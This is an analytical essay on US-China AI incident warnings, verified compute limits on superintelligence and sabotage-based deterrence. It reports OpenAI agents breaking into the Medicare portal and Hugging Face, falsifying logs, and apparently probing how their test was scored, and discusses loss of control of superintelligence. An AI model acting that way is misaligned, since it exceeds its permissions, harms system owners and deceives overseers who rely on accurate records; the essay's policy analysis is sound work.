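Companies still have a lot of discretion over the second step. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to the Australian parliament in October and said they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australia plans to introduce a bill in 2027. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would both need such a duty before they could agree on when to notify each other.

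In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, agree that reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped. But they expect a channel to take time to negotiate, so they think governments should start negotiating one now and improve domestic reporting along the way.

Analysts agree less about the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Elmgren and Koh would count only sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. The break-in at the Medicare portal meets Triolo's test but neither of the others. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that,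 at the talks before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats. That test would probably also exclude the Medicare break-in.

A high threshold spares both governments many trivial messages, but it also excludes small, unexplained intrusions, the incidents a rival is most likely to mistake for spying. The two governments could use a low threshold for contact between technicians and a much higher one for alerting a president. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that both leaders should be informed quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. She also separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Elmgren and Koh would keep attacks clearly attributed to a state out of the channel.

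Governments also have to decide who will send the warnings. Triolo expects each side to need dedicated technical staff, in an existing AI safety institution or a new regulator. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could lead for the United States, because it already hosts the American end of a centre for reducing nuclear risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government, would supply the expertise. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. They prefer civilian offices because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first.

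Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* doubts that either government has an office that could handle such warnings properly. CAISI knows the models best, but it is not a regulator and cannot compel companies to do anything. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has the president's authority to lead the trade negotiations that the dialogue grew out of, but his staff is small. China also lacks a clearly empowered body for judging the risks of advanced models. An engineer who understands an incident might therefore have to find an official who is allowed to tell Beijing and explain it to them first.

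### The Medicare portal and Hugging Face

OpenAI's warning to Australia shows how long these steps can take even between friends.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
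| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the break-in | 93 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |

Detecting the incident took longest. The Australian systems did not detect the intruder, and Albanese told reporters the government would investigate that failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI also missed the incident at first, and found it only because the July break-in at Hugging Face led it to review its old records. OpenAI searched 50 petabytes of data, using AI to pick out material for people to examine, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reported.

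OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell Australia, and it wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox, which also received hoaxes, once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. They saw the email on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began investigating on Monday whether the flaw was real.

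Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact. This was reasonable by the usual standard, since OpenAI had found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. But in its rating the agency gave little weight to the intruder's identity, which made the break-in a matter for the prime minister. On 19 September a minister's staffer asked whether anyone had told the country's AI Safety Institute. The agency's security chief replied that nobody had and offered to tell the institute the following week, according to Information Age.

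OpenAI has since apologised. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Nine days later another executive, Chris Lehane, promised Singapore immediate alerts, but only once OpenAI was confident that an incident had occurred, and named no deadline. He pointed out that some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to know at once. Both groups could get what they want if the first alert gave only the time and the target and later ones added the rest.

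The break-in at Hugging Face was reported sooner because the victim noticed it. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* notes that OpenAI reported this a day later. That was ten days after the attack began, rather than 84.

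If the company and the victim had been in rival states, the four days from 16 to 20 July might have been the most dangerous part of the incident. The victim would have known that somebody had attacked it, but the other government would have had nothing to report because the company had not yet identified its own agents. The agents had also falsified logs, which makes such delays more likely. The victim could not have worked out the motive either. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, concluded in August that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test they were taking was scored. A useful channel would therefore also let the victim ask whether an attack came from a system in the other country, and oblige that government to ask its companies.

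The Medicare warning would have failed earlier, because nobody knew about the intrusion for weeks. If OpenAI had spotted it on the first day, it would still have been free to keep quiet. Had it reported the break-in to Washington, officials might have found it too minor to pass on. And if OpenAI had written directly to a Chinese ministry, staff there would have had good reason to suspect a trick when an American company unexpectedly emailed them technical details about their own server.

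### What earlier channels achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an important message from Moscow took about half a day to reach President Kennedy. The two governments agreed on a direct line the next year. It used teleprinters, not telephones, so each side received a written text that it could translate carefully. In the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and American carriers sent aircraft to help. Washington used the line to tell Moscow where the planes were going, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was entering the war. An AI incident channel would have a very similar purpose.

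Leaders could also lie over the hotline. When President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had invited the troops. Carter said publicly that this was untrue.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with more routine dangers. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes collided. The two navies agreed not to stage mock attacks on each other's ships and to give notice of dangerous exercises. Their officers also met every year to review what had gone wrong. Serious incidents became rarer, and the meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The agreement was good at preventing accidents, but in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right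 to sail there.

The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 only after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires them to immediately report any nuclear accident whose radiation could harm another country, and to send details as they get them. Japan used this system after the Fukushima accident in 2011. However, when a thin cloud of radioactive ruthenium drifted across Europe in 2017, no state reported a release. Scientists traced the likely source to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident.

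Other countries can detect radiation, so a government that hides a reactor accident can expect its neighbours to find out. An AI agent may leave no sign that anyone abroad notices. Australia would probably not have known about the Medicare break-in if OpenAI had not disclosed it. A legal duty to report is therefore more important for AI than it was for reactors.

The record of crisis hotlines between Washington and Beijing is discouraging. Elmgren and Koh recount that Chinese officials did not answer hotline calls after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China left a separate defence line unused when US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and again during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. The defence line also requires 48 hours' notice, which would be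 far too long for an incident involving an AI agent that can do its damage in an hour.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take some encouragement from the talks between the American and Chinese militaries on safety at sea. They think such talks can last if they are held regularly, cover a narrow subject and benefit both sides. They propose a similar dialogue on AI, in which officials would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set up a procedure for warnings and review each incident afterwards. The design is sensible, but China cancelled the maritime talks, among others, over Pelosi's visit.

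### Whether a rival would tell the truth or answer

A warning reveals something about the sender. OpenAI's email to Australia was fairly harmless because it described the flaw and what the agent had done, but not how the model worked. It did show, however, that an unreleased model could find such flaws by itself. A warning may also reveal information about secret thresholds. Under an executive order of June 2026, American agencies are to use a classified test to decide which models have dangerous hacking abilities, partly because publishing the test could reveal what the United States itself can do, according to Asia Society. An American official could not tell China that a model had failed the test without revealing some of this information. The two governments could avoid the problem by defining incidents by their effects, regardless of the model's abilities.

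The receiver also has secrets to protect. If China confirmed that an agent had got into a ministry's server, it would also tell the United States which method worked and whether Chinese defenders had noticed. The rules should therefore allow the receiver to acknowledge a message without confirming any damage.

A state might also attack and then call it an accident. Such lies would make warnings less reliable, but not necessarily useless. Suppose that unexplained intrusions from country A into country B are equally likely to be accidents or attacks. A sends a warning after 80 of every 100 accidents, and a false one after 10 of every 100 attacks. For every 200 intrusions, B receives 90 warnings, of which 80 are true, so a warning raises the probability that an intrusion was an accident from 50 to 89 percent. If A lied after 60 of every 100 attacks, a warning would raise that probability to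 only 57 percent, and B would learn very little from it.

The channel also creates a risk when no warning comes. In the same example, B receives no warning for 20 accidents and 90 attacks, so the chance that an intrusion without a warning was an accident is 18 percent, down from 50 percent before the channel existed. If a company failed to report an accident, as OpenAI did for months, the accident would then look more like an attack than it would today. Elmgren and Koh accept that poor domestic reporting could cause this kind of confusion. That is a good reason to pass reporting laws soon after opening a channel, if not before.

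Services Australia took the Medicare portal offline because of OpenAI's email, and a hostile state might also use a false warning to try to make its rival switch off something more important, such as a power grid. The receiver would need its own experts to test a claim before acting on it. This took five days in Australia, so governments would have to do it much faster.

China's unanswered calls are a stronger objection. A written message arrives even if nobody wants to talk, and regular use keeps the line staffed. American and Soviet operators tested the Moscow line around the clock by sending each other harmless texts, often passages from literature. Elmgren and Koh likewise want frequent exchanges outside emergencies. They worry that China could demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements, and think the best protection is for both governments to fear the same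 accidents. There are signs of this fear in China, where a national emergency plan from 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But Beijing could still stop answering during the next dispute over Taiwan.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say that a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines is too ambitious for now. They propose that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to compare risks and safeguards, and perhaps commit to contacting each other between meetings if something urgent happens. In practice this is close to the voluntary channel that Elmgren and Koh describe, and the experts would at least know whom to call. But if nobody is on duty to receive it, a warning could go unread for more than a day and then unchecked over a weekend, as OpenAI's did in Australia.

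## The case for verified limits on development

A warning comes only after something has gone wrong, and if a superintelligence escaped human control, there might be nobody left to act on the warning. Some researchers therefore want states to agree not to build one until people know how to control it, and to verify each other's compliance in the meantime. They argue that no other approach removes both the race to build superintelligence and the danger of losing control of it. A lead does not protect a country that loses control of its own system, and threats of sabotage give every government a reason to hide or fortify its project.

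The limit has to be mutual because the race would continue if only one country stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The limit also has to be verified, because in a Stag Hunt each state holds back only if it can see that the others are doing so.

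Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Their argument holds even if this outcome is far from certain. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The MIRI researchers consider a 10 percent risk far too high to accept, since nuclear regulators act on risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

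### The regime, part by part

In August 2026 another MIRI researcher asked in *The Closing Window* whether governments that decided to restrain AI in a few years would still be able to (Barnett, 2026). Barnett describes a regime with four parts: a cap on training compute, the consolidation of hardware in monitored buildings, restrictions on research, and international verification. He takes the regime from the MIRI draft agreement, which supplies the numbers, so the two papers are not independent support for it.

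The cap applies to the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A single multiplication, for example, is one FLOP.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it first |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

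The cap of 10²⁴ operations is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the cap. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another at that scale. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit training compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

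A government can only enforce the cap if it knows where the chips are, so any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared, monitored building within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Large data centres could stay where they are, and companies that had to move a small cluster would still own it and could use it remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

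The research restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, allow training to be spread over many small sites, or improve AI chips. Without these restrictions, the cap would lose its effect as researchers learned to train equally capable models with less compute. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

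Verification would rest mainly with the United States and China. They would form an executive council, and each would run its own checks alongside a shared technical body. If the council called for an inspection of a suspicious site, the host country would have 24 hours to open it. But the council would decide by consensus, so as the draft stands, either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the draft takes the idea of these inspections, avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

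### What company staff and Amodei asked for

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324 signatures, including that of Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace AI progress deliberately (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

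The open letter from frontier lab employees did not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise reads it as a request to prepare for coordination later. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that employees would take this to the government and not just to their employers because no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. The US government had already shown that it could hold up American models, though such measures do not slow Chinese developers. Fortune reported that export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

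Amodei went further in September with an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators at AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others to do the same.

Barnett's recommendations for today are closer to the staff letter than to the MIRI treaty. He wants governments to locate AI chips, steer small buyers towards renting computing power, keep chip manufacturing in few places, and fund research on monitoring. A government could do all of this without believing that development should stop. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with confidence-building measures and transparency, but they want these to lead to a halt that might last for decades.

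### How one state could check another

Suppose the United States and China have signed, and China wants to know whether the United States is complying.

1. China counts the chips. A few companies make almost all advanced AI chips, and one, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them. Inspectors could compare its production records with sales records and with what American owners declare. The records exist, so this could work today for new chips. It works less well for old ones, since smugglers and resellers leave gaps in the paperwork.

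2. China looks for data centres that nobody has declared. Satellites can spot the power lines, substations and waste heat of a site with 10,000 H100s or more. This works today. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and think it may be quite difficult to find those with fewer than 100.

3. China checks what the declared chips are doing. The American owner declares which jobs it has run. Inspectors repeat a small part of each job on chips they trust and see whether the results match. They also measure how much electricity the building used. If the declared jobs explain only 60 percent of it, the chips have probably done something else as well. Inspectors could also attach devices to the cables between chips and compare the traffic with the declared jobs. These methods exist as prototypes at best.

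4. China sends people inside. Inspectors can see at once whether a building is a data centre, and cameras and seals can show whether anybody has moved the equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. The methods are old and reliable, but no state has agreed to admit a rival's inspectors to its AI data centres.

5. The two sides protect their secrets. The files that make up the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so an inspector could carry one out on a portable drive. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data from the site. A better solution, much like the AI inspector that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, would be to let a small group of computers that both sides have secured do the checking. This is still a proposal.

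The third step is the weakest. Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified. But they also concluded that, until engineers had done much more work, a determined state could probably get around both the security features inside chips and the devices attached to them. A year later, Barnett still wanted monitoring to advance beyond "prototypes and demonstrations".

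There are two cruder ways to do the third step. The first is for inspectors to require slow cables between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables would hamper training but still allow a chatbot to answer questions. That difference holds for the training methods of 2025, but companies continue to publish ways of training over slower connections. The second is to switch the chips off and have inspectors confirm that they stay off. That would work today, but it would shut down every service that runs on them.

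A government could also find violations that technical monitoring misses by interviewing engineers, protecting those who report violations, and using its spies. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to start now. How well these programmes would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret project with 2,000 staff is more likely to leak than one with 20, and an engineer in an authoritarian state takes a much greater risk by speaking up.

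### A chip that keeps its own record

Hardware-enabled guarantees would build the checks into the equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a guarantee processor, a smaller second chip that sits next to the AI chip and can prove to outsiders what the AI chip has done or will be able to do.

Suppose China has a data centre with 20,000 of these devices and has promised not to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in any training run. The guarantee processors count the operations in each run. When a run ends below the limit, they send American inspectors a signed message that confirms this and reveals nothing about the code or the data. If a run reaches the limit, they stop the AI chips unless both governments have sent permission to continue. If an engineer opens the sealed case to remove the guarantee processor, the device disables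 itself.

The United States would trust the message only if it trusted the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two processors, one designed by each side, and locking the device whenever their outputs differ. Each side could also build the sealed cases for the other's chips, since it would want to make a case the other could not open.

Somebody could still slip faulty devices into production, so under the proposal inspectors would pick one device in every thousand at random and take it apart. If a cheat had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one of them. With 5,000, the chance would be over 99 percent. Inspectors are therefore likely to catch a cheat who needs thousands of chips for a large training run, but less likely to catch somebody who wants to copy a finished model out of the system, for which one faulty device may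 be enough.

All of this is a proposal. Some security chips on the market already do parts of the job, but their makers designed them to handle commercial risks, not to withstand a hostile government. Scher and colleagues expect developing suitable chips to take two to five years, and adapting existing ones to take perhaps another year or two. Unadapted chips would still need inspectors.

### How small a hidden site could be

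The number of days a training run takes is the total number of operations divided by the number that the chips perform in a day. The following calculation uses these assumptions:

- The hidden site uses H100s and does its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Each chip can then perform at most about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, twice its rate with 16-bit numbers.
- The chips achieve half of this maximum on average. Scher and colleagues call that realistic but optimistic.
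- They run day and night without failures, and doubling the number of chips halves the time.
- They have enough memory and fast enough connections for the model.
- Each chip draws 700 watts. Cooling and other equipment would add to this.
- A dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real figure.

One chip then performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so 10²⁴ FLOP takes roughly 11,700 chip-days. Scher and colleagues made the judgements in the last column.

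| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (the limit) | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Power for the chips | Could others find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | 11 kW | Very hard |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | 70 kW | Hard |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | 700 kW | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | 7 MW | Probably |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 70 MW | Yes |

A cheat willing to wait a year could break the limit with about 32 chips. They would fit into four ordinary AI servers, cost around $1 million at 2025 prices and use 22 kilowatts, so they could sit in a locked room in an office building, where no satellite would find them. But the resulting model would have taken less compute to train than DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can already download.

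To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, a cheat would need about 3,200 chips and more than 2 megawatts. That number of chips falls between the 1,000 that inspectors might miss and the 10,000 that they would probably find. If the chips achieved only a quarter of their maximum speed, the cheat would need twice as many. Under these assumptions, nobody can yet say whether verification would work for hidden sites of the size that matters most.

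### Whether the limits would hold

The compute needed for a dangerous model has been falling, but the calculation treats it as fixed. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability drops by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the slowest rate, three years of progress would reduce the 10²⁶ FLOP run to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the site with 1,000 hidden chips would finish it in 43 days instead of 3.2 years. At the fastest rate, one year of progress would cut the time to 20 days. The technical body could lower the cap in response, but each cut would bring smaller clusters under inspection, and eventually ordinary home computers. Barnett and the draft therefore both rely on the research restrictions to stop this progress.

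Research is harder to detect than a data centre, because a new training method can begin as a few pages of mathematics and a test on a handful of chips. Scher and colleagues reply that few people can do frontier research. They put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in their companies. Governments could also pay them to do something else, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists. If 50 famous researchers vanished from public view, foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with common hardware could pursue a different approach to AI. The measures they propose do little about such a group.

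The draft also does little about research by AI systems. It said in August 2025 that existing models could not obviously speed up the development of superintelligence much, so inspectors only had to watch training. A year later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies were asking for tools to pace automated AI development, which suggests that this judgement is out of date. If finished models can do the research, inspectors also have to watch what people use them for. That is harder than watching training, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. A government also could not prove that it had deleted a dangerous model, because it could have kept a copy. For this reason, Barnett wants limits in place before anyone trains one.

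Supporters answer the objection about hidden sites by saying that a secret project has to buy chips, draw power and employ people, and that an inspector needs to find only one of these trails. The chips are the weak point in this reply. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and even the lower figure is about 30 times what the cheat in the calculation needs for a 10²⁶ run. Military data centres are another gap, since a government may refuse to show them to a rival whatever they contain. A cheat could also divide a run among many clusters small enough to escape the rules. The draft limits the memory and connections of unmonitored clusters to make this harder, and Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic, though he doubts that this would catch a skilled adversary.

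Someone must then act on a violation. The draft allows sanctions against a small state first and, as a last resort, cyberattacks, the seizure of chips or air strikes. The parties promise not to treat these measures as aggression. This makes the threat of sabotage part of a treaty, with rules on when a state may carry it out and when it must stop. The rules may not help much if China or the United States is the violator, because either country can block the council from finding that it broke the agreement. The other could only denounce the violation, act on its own or leave the agreement.

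The draft leaves existing data centres in place so that people can keep using today's AI. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days, so there might be little time to decide on a response. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might have extended this to a decade or more, but the draft rejects that option because too much useful AI would be lost. It relies on monitoring and political will instead.

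They also admit that the agreement would forgo benefits from better AI, give up the American lead and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, such as the power to track researchers. They reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Readers have little reason to accept this trade if they doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence soon, and the authors acknowledge that governments were not ready to accept it either.

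### When rivals have accepted inspection

The United States proposed something at least as ambitious in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have given up its bombs, but only once the system of control was working. Until then, the United States would have been the only country that had bombs or knew how to make them. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

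*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those that discuss the Baruch Plan blame its failure on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. By then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

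However, that treaty did not require the superpowers to open their own arsenals to inspection. They agreed to intrusive inspections of each other only in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991. The 1987 treaty allowed inspectors to be stationed outside a former missile factory for up to 13 years and to weigh or X-ray vehicles that came out, but not to go inside.

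Barnett cites START as evidence that states will accept invasive monitoring despite deep mistrust. The two sides did distrust each other, but they signed more than 40 years after the Baruch Plan, when their arsenals were roughly equal and the Cold War was ending. The record suggests that rivals accept inspection when signing would not lock either side into a disadvantage, both fear having no agreement more than being inspected, and inspectors see little beyond what they came to check.

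By that standard, it would be hard to win support for the MIRI draft today. China could object that a freeze leaves the United States with most of the world's AI chips and the best existing models. Americans could object, as MIRI concedes, that it gives up their lead. Boudreaux and colleagues expect no such agreement until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean. A crisis could change this quickly. Baker and colleagues point to the cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis, and Hatz describes how the shock of the atomic bomb made radical plans respectable for a few years. Governments could make better use of such a moment if verification methods already worked.

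The nuclear comparison fits AI chips better than it fits AI. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are scarce and difficult to make, and only a few suppliers can produce them. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two thirds every year, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not, and a trained model can be copied onto a portable drive. Private companies build most advanced AI, and the same data centre can train a dangerous model or run a hospital's software. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the destructive power of nuclear weapons was clear after Hiroshima. Finally, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived four more countries getting the bomb, but the MIRI researchers think that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could be catastrophic.

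## Whether threats of sabotage would prevent a conflict or start one

The MIRI draft would allow attacks on AI projects only as a last resort under a treaty, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on the threat of sabotage from the start. Such a threat deters a state under four conditions:

1. Its rival can see the forbidden act, and both sides know what the act is.
2. The state believes that its rival would carry out the threat.
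3. The sabotage would do enough damage to defeat the purpose of the act.
4. The state is better off if it holds back.

A speed limit usually meets all four conditions. A camera measures the car's speed, the police send fines, a fine outweighs the few minutes saved, and a driver who keeps to the limit pays nothing. MAIM does not fully meet any of the conditions today, though its supporters have answers to much of the criticism.

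### Whether a rival could see the forbidden act

Spies can count chips and data centres, but these counts may be a poor measure of a country's progress in AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than the leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms. Senior American officials said it had surprised them. Arnold (2025) uses this case in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* to argue that governments would also have to track new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data, all of which are much easier to hide than data centres.

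Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, sees three further problems. Progress could jump too quickly for spies to report it and leaders to decide what to do. The work is spread over many companies and sites, with at least a dozen laboratories developing advanced models in the United States alone. Spying can cause conflict, because an agent who finds out how far a project has got may also learn how to copy it. Each state would have reason to keep its work secret and to spread false information that made it look less advanced.

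A state with poor information might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage the service. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until China was far ahead. Even good spies would raise many false alarms if forbidden projects were rare. Suppose a country has 100 large AI data centres, two of which house a forbidden project. Its rival's spies identify both, but also wrongly suspect 5 percent of the other 98. They would report about seven sites, about five of them harmless. If they required stronger evidence before reporting a site, they might miss one of the two that house the forbidden project.

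Arnold fears that this uncertainty could push both sides towards attacking first. If a state thought its rival suspected it of being close to superintelligence, it would expect sabotage and might act before the rival did.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think MAIM would reduce the danger because it includes regular talks, transparency and verification. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates these problems, but it does not show that MAIM would solve them. Arnold points out that the AI-assisted inspections supporters hope for do not exist yet and might arrive too late. Delaney accepts that a sudden jump in progress could catch China unawares, but he would find one surprising because progress has been fairly steady.

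The two sides also need to agree on what is forbidden. Hendrycks and Khoja's main threshold is an intelligence recursion, but they report that David Abecassis of MIRI feared it would be over too soon for a rival to respond. The earlier threshold they suggest in response would leave more time, but it would also forbid more ordinary research, so states would find it harder to accept.

Other critics complained that MAIM had no clear thresholds. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. But courts decide what "reasonable" means in a particular case, and no court could do this for the United States and China. Hendrycks and Khoja also argued that if talks fail, an early, mild act of sabotage can show the target that it has crossed a line. The sabotage would have to be open, because the target might otherwise mistake the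 damage for an accident.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

A government will threaten a rival's AI project only if it thinks the project could be dangerous. Abecassis, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that powerful states would have the foresight to consider such aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree. They say many American security analysts already know the arguments about superintelligence, and their Chinese counterparts are probably just as alert. This may be true of analysts, but presidents and party leaders would have to give the order. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it. A government that does not understand the threat or take it seriously could continue a project that its rival is prepared to attack.

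*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, also warned that states might attack prematurely because of poor intelligence about a rival's progress. One of the three restated their case in Geopolitics of AGI's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argued that the threat was not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also thought neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war.

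The number of targets matters less if most of the dangerous work happens in a few large data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a state would not have to hit every site, because powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. That would stop a rival from adding chips, but the rival could keep using those it already had.

States are willing to attack data centres in wartime. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence about whether a state would bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country such as the United States or China.

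### What happens if cyber defences improve

Wildeford and Delaney argued that MAIM would be less reliable than nuclear deterrence because the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish or might be unable to retaliate. MAIM stops a project in advance, so it does not require retaliation, but the sabotage has to work. A nuclear power can deter an attack if a few of its missiles would survive, whereas a saboteur has to reach the right computers, and the developer may have copies of its model elsewhere.

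Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage would stay possible for long. Even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have had a large effect, and governments find it hard to severely damage a specific target. Leading AI projects will probably also become better protected. They could use many AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, and better surveillance would make it harder for a foreign agent to damage equipment unnoticed.

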